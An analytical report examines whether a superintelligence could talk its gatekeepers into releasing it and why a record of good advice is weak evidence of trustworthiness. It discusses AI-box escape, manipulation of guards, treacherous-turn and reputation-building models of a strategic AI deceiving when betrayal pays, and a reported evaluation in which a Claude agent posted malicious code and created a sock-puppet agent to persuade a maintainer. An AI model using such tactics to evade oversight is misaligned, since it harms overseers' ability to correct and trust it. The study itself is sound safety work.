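# Could a superintelligence talk its way out of human control, and is brilliant advice a reason to trust it?

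## What the question asks and what human control consists of

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and dealing with people. Nobody has yet had one to test, but mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have asked since the 1950s whether people could keep such a machine under control. Much of their debate is about what it could do with words alone. An AI that can only write messages may still escape by persuading a reader who is able to release it.

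Suppose a company keeps a new model on a computer with no network connection. One engineer on the night shift reads what it writes and has orders never to plug in the network cable. Over a few weeks, her messages to the model reveal that her brother is ill. The model describes a treatment, correct as far as she can tell, and writes that it needs a genetics database to finish the work. She plugs in the cable. We can call this the argument route.

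An AI could also gain power without having to argue for it, because people come to rely on its advice and stop checking it. This report calls that the reliance route. For example, a health ministry might ask an AI how to share out hospital beds. For a year a committee checks every recommendation and finds nothing wrong. The next year it checks one in ten. By the fourth year the chair signs the list without reading it, and one day the list includes a proposal that the AI also run the ministry's drug purchasing.

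Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, named both dangers: a machine that only answers questions might win over its guards, or it might become so important to the economy that "we dare not turn it off". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, similarly distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control. The two can overlap, since an AI with plans of its own could set out to become indispensable, and then the ministry's slide into not reading would be part of the plan. People might also choose to give up control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of highly agentic AI, meaning AI that acts on its own in pursuit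 of goals, as another way of losing control.

### Aims, persuasion and trust

An AI is misaligned when its aims differ from those of the people it should be serving. Its "aims" here are the outcomes it tends to bring about, whether or not it is conscious. Training can produce misalignment without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that learned to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment they describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

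Most of the worry about both routes depends on misalignment. If the ministry's AI shares the ministry's aims, the unread list does much less damage. It could still do some, because a system could malfunction even if researchers solved alignment (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025).

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. The engineer's case shows why the broader term matters. If the treatment is real and the model does need the database, she may have been told no lies, yet she still plugged in the cable. A guard who is good at spotting lies is therefore protected against only some kinds of persuasion.

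Competence and trustworthiness are also separate qualities. A competent adviser is good at finding the right answer, and a trustworthy one gives its honest best answer even when another would serve it better. A financial adviser who knows every fund on the market but takes a secret commission from one of them is competent but untrustworthy, while an honest uncle who is bad with numbers has only the second quality. A track record, meaning an adviser's past recommendations and how they turned out, is direct evidence of competence. It is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that it includes occasions when a bad answer would have benefited the adviser. In what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough, so no such occasion arises until it is too late.

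### The parts of control

Official definitions of lost control differ in how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues compared these and other definitions and proposed a scale. It runs from a "deviation" that people contain fairly easily, through events they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to human extinction. The engineer's cable might count as a deviation if a colleague pulls it out in the morning before much has happened.

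Human control can be defined most simply as people's practical ability to refuse, correct, restrict or switch off an AI. The word "practical" matters because people can keep the formal right to do these things after they have lost the ability.

Refusing advice is the part of human control that people exercise most often and notice least. Besides being free to refuse, a person must know enough to suspect that the advice is wrong and have another way of getting the work done. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points to the loss of skill after long use of AI, and to organisations that cut staff on the assumption that AI can replace them. After either change, a manager can still reject the advice but may have no alternative.

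Correcting the system means changing how it behaves, by retraining it or rewriting its instructions. Usually only the developer can retrain a model, so a customer who finds a fault has to persuade the developer to fix it.

Limiting access means restricting both what the AI can reach and what it may do there. Stix and colleagues call these "affordances", such as an internet connection, and "permissions", the authority to use affordances in particular ways. They recommend granting only the minimum that a task needs, an old rule in computer security. They also warn that a future, highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of both. A series of requests that each seem reasonable at the time could therefore gain an AI as much access as a single brilliant argument.

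Switching the system off is the simplest form of control when it runs on one computer in one room. If it runs as a service in many data centres and hospitals use it every hour, someone has to find all the copies and then accept the damage from stopping them.

These abilities can fail separately. Chin and colleagues describe how control works as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The ministry can still intervene because it has kept its off switch, but it has stopped sensing, so it can't know when to use the switch. Chin and colleagues also define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could in principle keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without commanding the AI directly. They could also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining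 anything. The narrower meaning suits the present question better, because the question is what a person with a veto will do with it.

### Who holds it, and why numbers matter

An AI's gatekeeper is the person or group whose consent it needs to gain freedom or power. The gatekeeper may be a single operator in charge of a cable or a committee that approves each new permission. It may also be a company, which can retrain the model or withdraw it from sale; a state, which can forbid a use or order a shutdown; or the public, which can vote and can decline to use the product. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to whoever is supposed to have it. For example, a company may control its AI while the citizens whose benefits the AI calculates have no say.

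The number of gatekeepers matters less than how their votes combine. For illustration, we can assume that an AI has a one in ten chance of persuading any given person.

| Who must agree to the release | Chance that the AI gets out |
|---|---|
| One guard | 10% |
| Any one of five guards | 41% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% |
| All five, who all follow the same expert | 10% |

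The 41% is one minus the chance that all five hold firm (0.9⁵). Adding people makes the door more likely to be opened if any one of them can open it, but far less likely if all of them must agree and each decides independently. If all five defer to one expert, who is no harder to persuade than anyone else, the committee protects only as well as a single guard.

A similar calculation applies when people come to rely on the system's advice. If five reviewers each have a 50% chance of independently spotting a harmful recommendation, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. If four of them sign because they assume the fifth has read it, the chance falls to 50%. A spotless track record weakens the reviewers' independence more than any argument addressed to one person, because all five see the same record and it gives each of them the same reason to stop reading. If all five stop, the chance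 is zero, whatever the committee's rules require.

### From the confined machine to the connected one

In 1951, Alan Turing imagined that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more hopeful. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected machines that would make useful political and economic suggestions, and thought there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control. He guessed the date would be 1978. He wrote that people would take the advice provided that it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". This is partly a joke, but it also presents the reliance route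 as good news. Good asked that the machines be properly "motivated", but did not go into how anyone would tell whether they were.

Three years later Good wrote his best-known sentence, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. According to Gizmodo, writers who quote it often drop the ending, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is circular, because people would be relying on the machine for advice about how to control it, and that advice is worth having only if the machine is already trustworthy. Competence would not be enough, since a brilliant machine with other aims would know which advice to leave out.

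One proposal was to confine the machine and let it only answer questions. Armstrong discussed such an "oracle" in detail. Its builders could seal it in a cage that blocks radio signals and give it no moving parts. They could restrict its answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that manipulating its guards would take far longer, and reset it after each run to disrupt long plans. He recognised that guards could still be persuaded, and cited role-played AI-box games in which a human playing the AI sometimes talked a human guard into releasing it. He still thought the box worth building, because it would block every physical means of escape and leave only the social ones.

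Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ran those games, and Nate Soares think the trade-off is worse than that. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that any channel wide enough to be useful is wide enough to do harm. Their example is an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice. If the point of the project is technology that no human could invent, Alice will have to carry out steps she doesn't understand, and the AI will act through her. This is a strong point against relying on the box alone, because the AI can affect the world even if the box holds, the switch works and nobody has talked Alice into releasing anything. The only control left is her ability to refuse an instruction, and she has no good grounds for refusing. The argument is weaker against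 modest uses, where Alice can check the answer herself.

In any case, developers did not build the box. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that sceptics used to say nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and they now find that debate rather quaint. Companies connect their models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to users' email and calendars. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to carry AI into higher-stakes work, including some defence and government settings. AI companies also rely heavily on AI themselves. Anthropic said that its Claude model wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Its engineers can still decline to use Claude, but declining becomes harder with each month that they use it.

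People are now also debating whether to hand over authority on purpose. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should do so in many cases. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that chief executive Dario Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will.

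### Why no single study can settle it

Nobody can put a superintelligence in front of a gatekeeper to see whether it talks its way out. Even if somebody could, and the system made no attempt, the result would be hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that current models regularly recognise when they are being tested. A misaligned system that recognised the test would have good reason to behave as well as a trustworthy one until the test was over.

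Bengio and colleagues argue that to escape human control, an AI needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against people's wishes, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A study usually examines only one of these. An experimenter who measures how well a model changes minds learns about a capability, but very little about whether the model would use it on the people overseeing it or have the opportunity to do so. Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, evidence about its risks arrives slowly, and acting early and waiting both have drawbacks.

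Each kind of evidence covers only part of the question. Theorists can discuss a superintelligence directly, which no experimenter can, but their conclusions are only as good as their premises. Researchers have staged games and experiments in which a person can release a machine or switch it off. These involve the right decision, but the stakes are mostly pretend. Randomised trials measure AI persuasion far more precisely, but they usually test its effect on political opinions or donations, which is different from persuading someone to give up control of a machine. Experiments on advice track how people come to rely on an adviser that keeps being right, typically over a much shorter time than the ministry's four years. Researchers can also observe real users doing their jobs with deployed systems, but they don't know what those users would have done otherwise.

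The longest records of how checks slowly disappear inside an institution concern human beings. Case histories of organisations that stopped checking a brilliant leader are detailed, but they heavily overrepresent disasters, because those are the cases people thought worth writing up. Statistical studies of powerful leaders and weak boards correct some of this bias by including cases that ended well. Neither kind of evidence involves a superintelligence, though a board that cannot follow its chief executive's reasoning is in a position similar to Alice's. Researchers have also begun to test the remedy by having a weaker judge check a more capable adviser on questions whose answers the experimenter already knows.

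## Arguments over how far talk alone could go

In 2002 Yudkowsky published a short imagined dialogue that still frames this dispute. One speaker proposes sealing an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other replies that a mind faster and better than a human one "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The first speaker can't imagine what a machine could write to do that, because a person can always say no.

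The two speakers are arguing about whether an AI could persuade its guard to release it, which is harder than escaping. Yudkowsky turned the dialogue into a role-played game in which the AI wins only if the guard sincerely decides to let it go. Tricking the guard into typing the wrong words does not count, nor does getting the guard to accept a blueprint for a machine that the AI could use to break out. A real AI could use either trick, and Yudkowsky remarks that where security is lax it could talk to a night janitor with a phone. So a person can consistently believe that no AI could persuade a determined guard to release it, and that it would get out anyway.

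### The case that talk would be enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, which also include hacking and strategic planning. With it, a confined AI could talk its gatekeepers into releasing it, and a free one could recruit supporters or sway governments. Bostrom argues that an AI without this skill can acquire it later if it is good at improving its own abilities.

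Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, predicted that AI would manipulate people to stop them from switching it off (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*). In *AI* (2025), an interview on The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart, the host asked why anybody should fear a machine that people can unplug. Hinton replied that it would talk to the person in charge of unplugging it and persuade him that doing so was a very bad idea. He added that a person who wants to invade the US capital doesn't have to go there, and only has to be good at persuasion.

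Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a more recent comparison by Hinton, who likens people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. As an argument about persuasion, the comparison is weaker than it seems, because an adult can fail to talk a five-year-old into wearing a coat, and adults often get their way by picking the child up instead.

These statements rest on several premises, some of which could be true while others are false. One is that the AI would understand its listener better than any human persuader does. Hinton expects AI to become emotionally smarter than people and so better at manipulating them, according to TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests that a superintelligence could guess each person's weaknesses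 and find arguments to suit them. He thinks good intentions would not protect a listener, because the AI could offer an altruist a world without poverty or disease. A player of the box game gives some support to the premise in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, advising readers never to play against a friend, partly because a friend can tailor the arguments better. Everyday experience also suggests that knowing people helps in persuading them, but it is less clear how far the advantage extends, since couples who have been married for twenty years know each other extremely well and still cannot always persuade each other.

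The AI could also search for the most effective thing to say. A human negotiator thinks of a few options and picks one, while a fast machine could draft a million replies, check each against its model of the listener and send the best. If, for illustration, the effects of possible messages follow a bell curve, the best of 100 messages is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of a million is about 4.9 better, so searching ten thousand times as many messages does not quite double the gain.

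The AI can't try a million messages on one person, so it would also have to choose among them by their predicted effect. If its predictions correlate with the real effects at 0.3, it keeps only three tenths of the advantage from searching, or about 1.5 standard deviations. Searching therefore helps little without a good model of the listener.

The bell curve may be the wrong assumption, though. Computer scientists have found inputs, called adversarial examples, that look innocent to a person but make an AI model give a wildly wrong answer. If human minds have similar weak spots, a few rare messages could work far better than ordinary experience suggests. But the most direct way to construct adversarial examples uses full access to the model's internal numbers, and nobody has such access to a guard's brain.

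How far talk could go also depends on how often the AI can try, and on how many people. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying that when one copy of a model learns something, all the others know it. A failed attempt to persuade a guard in one building could therefore help a copy do better in the next. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines AI personal assistants that emotionally manipulate their users and take over more and more of their decisions, until the assistants effectively control large corporations.

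Having many conversations helps the AI only under certain conditions. If each conversation has an independent one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand conversations is 63%. But it may be that only one guard in a thousand can be persuaded, in which case a thousand conversations with the same guard are no better than one, and the AI needs new guards. Failed attempts may also be noticed. If each one carries a one in ten chance that somebody notices and shuts the system down, the AI's overall chance falls from 63% to about 1%. People who argue that the AI has to succeed only once are assuming that nobody is watching for failures.

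### The chess argument

When sceptics ask what the AI would actually say, Yudkowsky and others often answer with an analogy to chess. A beginner playing the best chess program cannot name the move that will beat him, since he would have to be as good as the program to do so, but he should still expect to lose. Similarly, our failure to think of a winning argument is weak evidence that a superintelligence could not find one.

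The chess comparison is a good answer to "I can't imagine what it would say", but it doesn't establish that a winning argument exists. We expect the program to win at chess because the stronger player has won countless games from an equal start. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because that game has a simple strategy that never loses.

"Always say no" looks like a strategy of that kind, but the guard has to keep to it for months while wanting something from the machine. Yudkowsky has also argued that the guard's confidence may be useful to the AI. A guard who is sure that nothing could persuade her will see no harm in talking to it at length and will skip other precautions. That is a fair warning, but it works best as advice to add other precautions, and someone who believes people can resist persuasion could sensibly follow that advice too.

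### The case for a ceiling

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. He is very likely right. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten words, but that doesn't mean any of them would work. Being able to predict how people will respond may not be enough to persuade them either, since someone who argues with creationists may be able to predict every reply and still never convert one.

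Caplan's example favors his side, however. He picked the act he has most reason to avoid and gave the machine ten words to get him to do it. The engineer with the sick brother, by contrast, talks to her machine every night for weeks, and it asks her for something she already half wants to do.

His ten words do raise the question of how much can pass through a narrow channel. A superhuman chess program with half its pieces missing would lose to a mediocre player. An AI that can only write has a similar handicap, since it has no money to offer and no history with the guard outside their conversations. The effect depends on the size of the handicap, because a strong chess program can start without a knight and still beat a club player.

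Engineers could make the channel narrower still. Twenty answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined", the restriction that Armstrong discussed, carry about 32 bits of information, roughly enough to pick two words out of a 50,000-word dictionary. That seems too little to charm a guard. Armstrong warned that the AI could still steer people through the content of its answers. It might, for example, answer "no" whenever they ask whether a certain safety method works. Such manipulation would be slow, and the guards could test some of the answers. The stronger objection is that, in practice, developers already let current systems converse at length and produce images, video and speech, so they have given back most of what a narrow channel would take away.

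Prisons are the nearest thing to a natural experiment. They hold many manipulative people who have years to work on their guards, and security is often imperfect, yet prisoners rarely talk their way out. This is decent evidence that an ordinary institution can hold persuaders of human ability when it is determined to. In one of the exceptions, two murderers broke out of a prison in Dannemora, New York, in 2015 using tools smuggled in by a civilian employee they had befriended, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to open the gate. Prisons also have an advantage over AI laboratories because nobody there hopes to make money from what prisoners could do with more freedom.

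In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He reasons that if speakers could regularly fool listeners in ways that harmed them, listeners would have evolved to stop paying attention, and communication would have broken down. Instead, people evolved a set of habits he calls "open vigilance". They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has interests that match their own. Mercier reviews propaganda, advertising, election campaigns and attempts at brainwashing, and finds that they mostly fail unless they push people in a direction those people already favoured.

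If Mercier is right, an AI would struggle to take over a population with slogans. His theory is less reassuring about the engineer, because people have to be open to persuasion as well as vigilant. Mercier holds that they do change their minds when a source they trust gives them good arguments, especially in conversation, where they can answer back. The engineer would find the treatment for her brother plausible and well argued, so only doubts about the AI's interests might stop her, and she has very little evidence about those.

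People also tend to believe a claim more readily when several others seem to hold it independently. An AI can supply those others itself, while a human con artist has to find accomplices and share the money with them. Field recounts a case that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described in Toronto in November 2026. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site. It then created a second agent that posed as a user of the software to convince the human maintainer that the request was reasonable.

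*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) disputes a different step in the argument, that being more intelligent makes one better at getting one's way. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, Patel argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstractions, then physicists should be running the world, but they are not. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Patel thinks that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, so a president is powerful because millions of people accept the government as legitimate. AI Impacts records a related objection, that people who own software far better than they are at some task have not generally been disempowered by it.

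Patel allows that somebody could build a digital mind with a politician's skills and drives, but he doubts that training a model to be very good at jobs such as coding will produce one. Other writers give this some support. A reader's comment under the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that evolution has optimised humans far more for persuading each other than for mathematics, so superhuman mathematics will probably arrive long before superhuman persuasion. Armstrong made a similar observation about evolution, but drew the more worrying conclusion that a machine that matched people socially would probably be far ahead of them in science, and so would have extraordinary things to offer even if it talked no better than they do.

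A commenter on Patel's essay replies that a human genius is one person, while an AI could run as thousands of near-identical copies that cooperate, with a physicist's understanding and a politician's instincts. This is a reason to expect more from an AI than from Trevithick, although people would still have to accept the copies' authority. To escape, though, the AI can use the authority someone already has, because it needs the consent of only the engineer whose badge opens the server room, not of a whole nation.

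### How much persuasion an escape needs

People disagree partly because they have very different degrees of persuasion in mind. A scale from the online debate divides these into levels. The last column is a judgement about what sort of gatekeeper each level might persuade.

| Level | What the AI can do | Gatekeeper it might overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Explain a well-supported point convincingly, but persuade less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman | A careless guard who sees no harm in the request |
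| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at a car dealership | A tired or sympathetic guard who can act alone |
| Charismatic leader | Win some people over to aims they never had before, as Steve Jobs, Hitler or Rasputin did | A guard who had resolved to refuse |
| Personalised mass leader | Do the same to many people at once, with a different approach to each | A committee, a company or much of the public |
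| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible | Most trained and suspicious guards |
| Arbitrary control | Produce any action that the listener's body can perform | Anyone |

The top two levels look doubtful. Hypnotists need willing and suggestible subjects, and even then can't get them to do just anything. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons with light, but they first had to make the cells sensitive to light and expose the brain. Triggering a seizure is also cruder than getting somebody to walk across a room and plug in a cable. To do that by sound or text alone, against the person's will, an AI might have to predict a brain in such detail that small errors would soon ruin the forecast, as they do with the weather. The argument that a superintelligence could talk its way out doesn't depend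 on either level being possible, so ruling them out wouldn't show that the box is safe.

An escape could happen at the second level, through ordinary persuasion. Salesmen and con artists talk people into breaking small rules every day, and if any one of five guards can open the door, the AI only has to win over the most sympathetic one. But even ordinary persuasion might be harder for a machine than for a person. Cinema audiences don't run from a train on the screen, however realistic it looks, because they know they are in a cinema. A guard who knows she is talking to a computer can likewise close the laptop without having to face someone she has upset the next day. Much everyday persuasion also relies on offering money, status or company, while a confined AI can offer only its answers, though an answer such as a cure for a disease may be enough.

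If every committee member must agree and each judges independently, the AI probably needs the third or fourth level. The fourth also requires access to a great many people, which a popular chatbot has from the start but a confined system lacks. It is uncertain whether the fourth level would achieve much more than an ordinary campaign. If people fall into about a hundred types according to what persuades them, advertisers and political parties already get most of the benefit of tailoring a message, and a separate version for each person would add little.

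### What history's persuaders could and couldn't do

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could pick a portfolio of human proxies and help them take over a nation without being much more persuasive than people already are. The essay grew out of an argument with a friend who believed in something like an efficient market for power, in which societies adapt to new tricks and push back, so nobody can hack one as they would hack a computer. The essay's counterexamples are Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte, who did this to their societies with human abilities.

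One objection is that such leaders never had complete control, because they depended on generals, officials and party members with their own plans. The essay replies that they had enough control. Stalin got his atomic bomb, and a ruler who can order that can also order the building of whatever factories an AI might need to operate without people. Modern surveillance would also make disobedient subordinates easier to catch. This reply seems right as far as it goes.

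The harder objection is that these men were lucky in their circumstances. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian imperial family because the tsarina was isolated and believed he could heal her haemophiliac son, and men he had not won over eventually murdered him. Jobs was famous for bending people's sense of reality, but his influence did not extend far beyond selling computers and phones. Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opportunity to take power.

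The essay's reply is that an AI could also wait years for a crisis and help to create one, as Leninists advised revolutionaries to do. Mass unemployment caused by AI might create one anyway. The essay also gives a statistical argument that dictators can't be a random sample of people, because an explicit, cunning desire for power is rare in general but much more common among dictators.

That argument shows that ambition and cunning help, but not that they are enough. Suppose that a country of 50 million people contains 5,000 with a dictator's ambition and cunning. One dictator comes to power in a generation, and the odds are even that he is one of the 5,000. Each of them then has a chance of about one in 10,000, against one in 100 million for anybody else. Ambitious and cunning people are therefore 10,000 times more likely to succeed, but they still nearly always fail. An AI that secretly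 backed all 5,000 would have an even chance of having the future dictator as its proxy, but it would have to keep 5,000 conspiracies secret. It would do better only if its help greatly improved a proxy's prospects, and the two sides disagree about whether it could.

The essay also describes a shorter route, in which an AI wins over the head of an AI company. This requires much less of the circumstances, because nobody has to start a revolution. These executives are obvious first targets because their careers select for people who expect AI to turn out well, and like everyone else they are fond of what they helped to make. Their models write code that runs almost everywhere, so winning over one chief executive could help an AI more than winning over a political party. The evidence that such a person would give way is thin, though. The essay cites users who have wrecked their lives serving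 a chatbot, but concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average. A chief executive usually has a board, lawyers and rivals who would notice a sudden conversion, but they might see nothing odd in a gradual one that also raised profits.

### Which premises are open to experiment

Experimenters can test several of these premises on today's systems. They can give an AI personal details about a random half of its listeners and compare the results to see how much a better model of the listener helps. They can vary the number of drafts it considers to see whether the gains level off, as the bell curve implies, or whether a few messages do far better than the rest. A word limit would show how much a narrow channel protects people. Experimenters can also test the vigilance Mercier describes by warning some listeners that the speaker has a hidden aim and measuring how much less they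 are persuaded than the others.

To find out whether repeated attempts help, researchers would have to send different persuaders to the same guards. If the same people hold out every time, choosing guards well is a real defence, but if different people give way each time, almost anyone will eventually. Testing Patel's doubt would mean comparing generations of models to see whether persuasive skill rises along with skill at coding and mathematics or falls behind.

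Applying those results to a superintelligence is an extrapolation. A steady rise in persuasiveness could still level off just beyond the range tested, and a plateau might mean only that current models have exhausted the techniques people already know. If no person or machine today can find a hypnotic message, that is only weak evidence that a much better searcher couldn't. The historical argument is even harder to test. Historians can compare crises that produced a dictator with similar ones that didn't, but they have few cases and can't check how 1917 would have gone with a less persuasive Lenin.

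## Why a record of brilliant advice is weak evidence of trustworthiness

Most people come to trust an adviser, such as a doctor or a mechanic, because past advice has worked, not because of a brilliant argument for trusting them. They then check the next recommendation less carefully. This usually serves them well, but it is riskier when the adviser may have its own reasons for wanting their trust.

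### Two hundred good recommendations

Suppose the health ministry is initially 90% confident that its AI is honest, meaning that it shares the ministry's aims and gives its best answer. The other 10% is the chance that the AI is strategic, meaning that it has its own aims and gives good advice as long as doing so serves them. On routine questions, an honest adviser gives good advice 98% of the time. A strategic adviser of the same ability does too, since it gains nothing by sending patients to the wrong hospital. The AI makes 200 recommendations, and they all turn out well.

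The ministry can update its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds that the adviser is honest, here 9 to 1, by the probability of the evidence if the adviser is honest divided by its probability if the adviser is strategic. For each good recommendation, this ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.98, which is one. The odds are therefore still 9 to 1 after 200 good recommendations, or after another 20,000, and the ministry should still be 90% confident that the adviser is honest.

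But the ministry has learned a great deal about the adviser's competence. An incompetent adviser that is right 93% of the time has about one chance in two million of getting all 200 right, while a competent one that is right 98% of the time has about one in 57. The record therefore favours competence by roughly 35,000 to 1. Even a record with four mistakes, the average for a competent adviser, would favour it by about 190 to 1.

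A record of brilliant advice sets a minimum for the adviser's ability but no maximum. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey by the economist Joel Sobel, gives the example of a pianist who can prove that she plays at least this well by playing, but can't prove that she plays no better, because her listeners may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. In the same way, the ministry can't tell from good bed lists whether its AI can also plan a deception.

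The 90% result depends on the two advisers behaving alike. The following figures, which keep the honest adviser at 98% and the starting confidence at 90%, show how much small differences between them matter over 200 cases.

| How often a strategic adviser gives good routine advice | Confidence in honesty after 200 good recommendations |
|---|---|
| 97% | 98.6% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 54% |

A strategic adviser that slips a little more often than an honest one, perhaps because it pushes its own aims too early, would probably have spoiled its record by now. But if a strategic adviser would take more care than an honest one, a flawless record is a bad sign, just as a con man who needs his victim's trust has a good reason to be punctual. Nobody at the ministry knows which row of the table applies, so the ministry can interpret the record only by guessing at the adviser's motives, which are what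 it wanted to find out.

If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. For 200 cases the limit is 1.5%, because a system with that failure rate would still get through 200 cases without a failure about 5% of the time. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the ministry would need about three million cases without a failure.

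The rule also applies only to cases like those 200. A proposal to have the AI run the ministry's drug purchasing differs from a bed list in subject, stakes and what the AI would gain. The ministry has seen no cases of that kind, so n is zero for this decision.

### The enemy who behaves like a friend

Economists have studied how long a strategic adviser would keep behaving well. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must repeatedly decide whether to believe an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can judge only by what the adviser does, because both kinds would claim to be friends, just as every job applicant would claim to be excellent if saying so were enough to earn a higher wage.

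In each round the adviser sees the facts and reports on them, and the listener acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy who lies gains something in that round, but the lie exposes him and nobody believes him again. He therefore tells the truth and builds up credibility when little is at stake, and lies when the gain exceeds the value of being believed later.

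To use invented numbers, suppose the ministry's trust gives a strategic AI one point a month of influence to use for its own purposes. Each month there is a 5% chance that the ministry replaces the AI whatever it does. The AI's future reputation is then worth 19 points (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on). If the ministry is certain to discover any lie, the AI lies only when it would gain more than 19 points. It would therefore be honest about the bed list, where a lie might gain it two or three points, but would lie to get control of drug purchasing, which might gain it 30.

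If the ministry checks only one recommendation in ten, as it did in its second year, the AI's expected loss from a lie falls from 19 points to 1.9, because it loses its reputation only if somebody catches the lie. Lying about beds then becomes worthwhile. By the fourth year, when the chair signs without reading, the expected loss is zero. The committee stopped reading because the AI had a good record, but the AI had built that record when it could still be caught.

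In this model, threatening to replace the AI regardless of its behaviour makes it exploit its reputation sooner. With a 20% monthly chance of replacement, that reputation is worth only four points to the AI. The ministry can keep the AI in line by threatening to replace it if it lies, provided the ministry has a good chance of noticing.

A patient enemy may pass up even a large gain. Axelrod (2011), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treats this as a general problem for governments, which must decide when to risk exposing a double agent and when to save him for a more important event. Suppose the ministry's AI expects a chance to gain 100 points in a year. It has a 54% chance of still being in place to take it, so waiting is worth at least 54 points on average, and the AI gives honest advice about drug purchasing as well. The ministry would then have seen its adviser resist a real temptation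 even though the adviser was still an enemy.

In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) adapt a model by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson to show how little a listener may learn from an adviser's record. A board appoints a chair, say of a trade union club, for each of five terms. A dull candidate is worth half a point per term. An able one is worth a full point if he follows the board's preferred policy and nothing if he follows the rival policy. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate shares its preference. If there were only one term, the board should choose the dull candidate.

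With five terms, one equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone) has the board appoint the able candidate, who follows its policy for three terms whatever he privately wants. After those three terms, the board's confidence that he is loyal is still one in three, because a disloyal candidate would have done the same. In the fourth term, a disloyal chair departs from the policy half the time, so following it raises the board's confidence to one half. If the board reappoints him for the fifth term, he follows his own preferences.

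The board can still expect about 4.2 points over the five terms, against 2.5 from the dull candidate. Relying on someone who may be an enemy can be sensible if his good behaviour is valuable and his betrayal would be bearable. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that an attractive job may keep a potential revolutionary quiet for a very long time without changing his ideology. In their example, though, a bad term leaves the board at most half a point worse off than it would be with the dull candidate. The calculation would be very different if a disloyal chair could use his fifth term to abolish the board.

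### When a lie looks like a mistake

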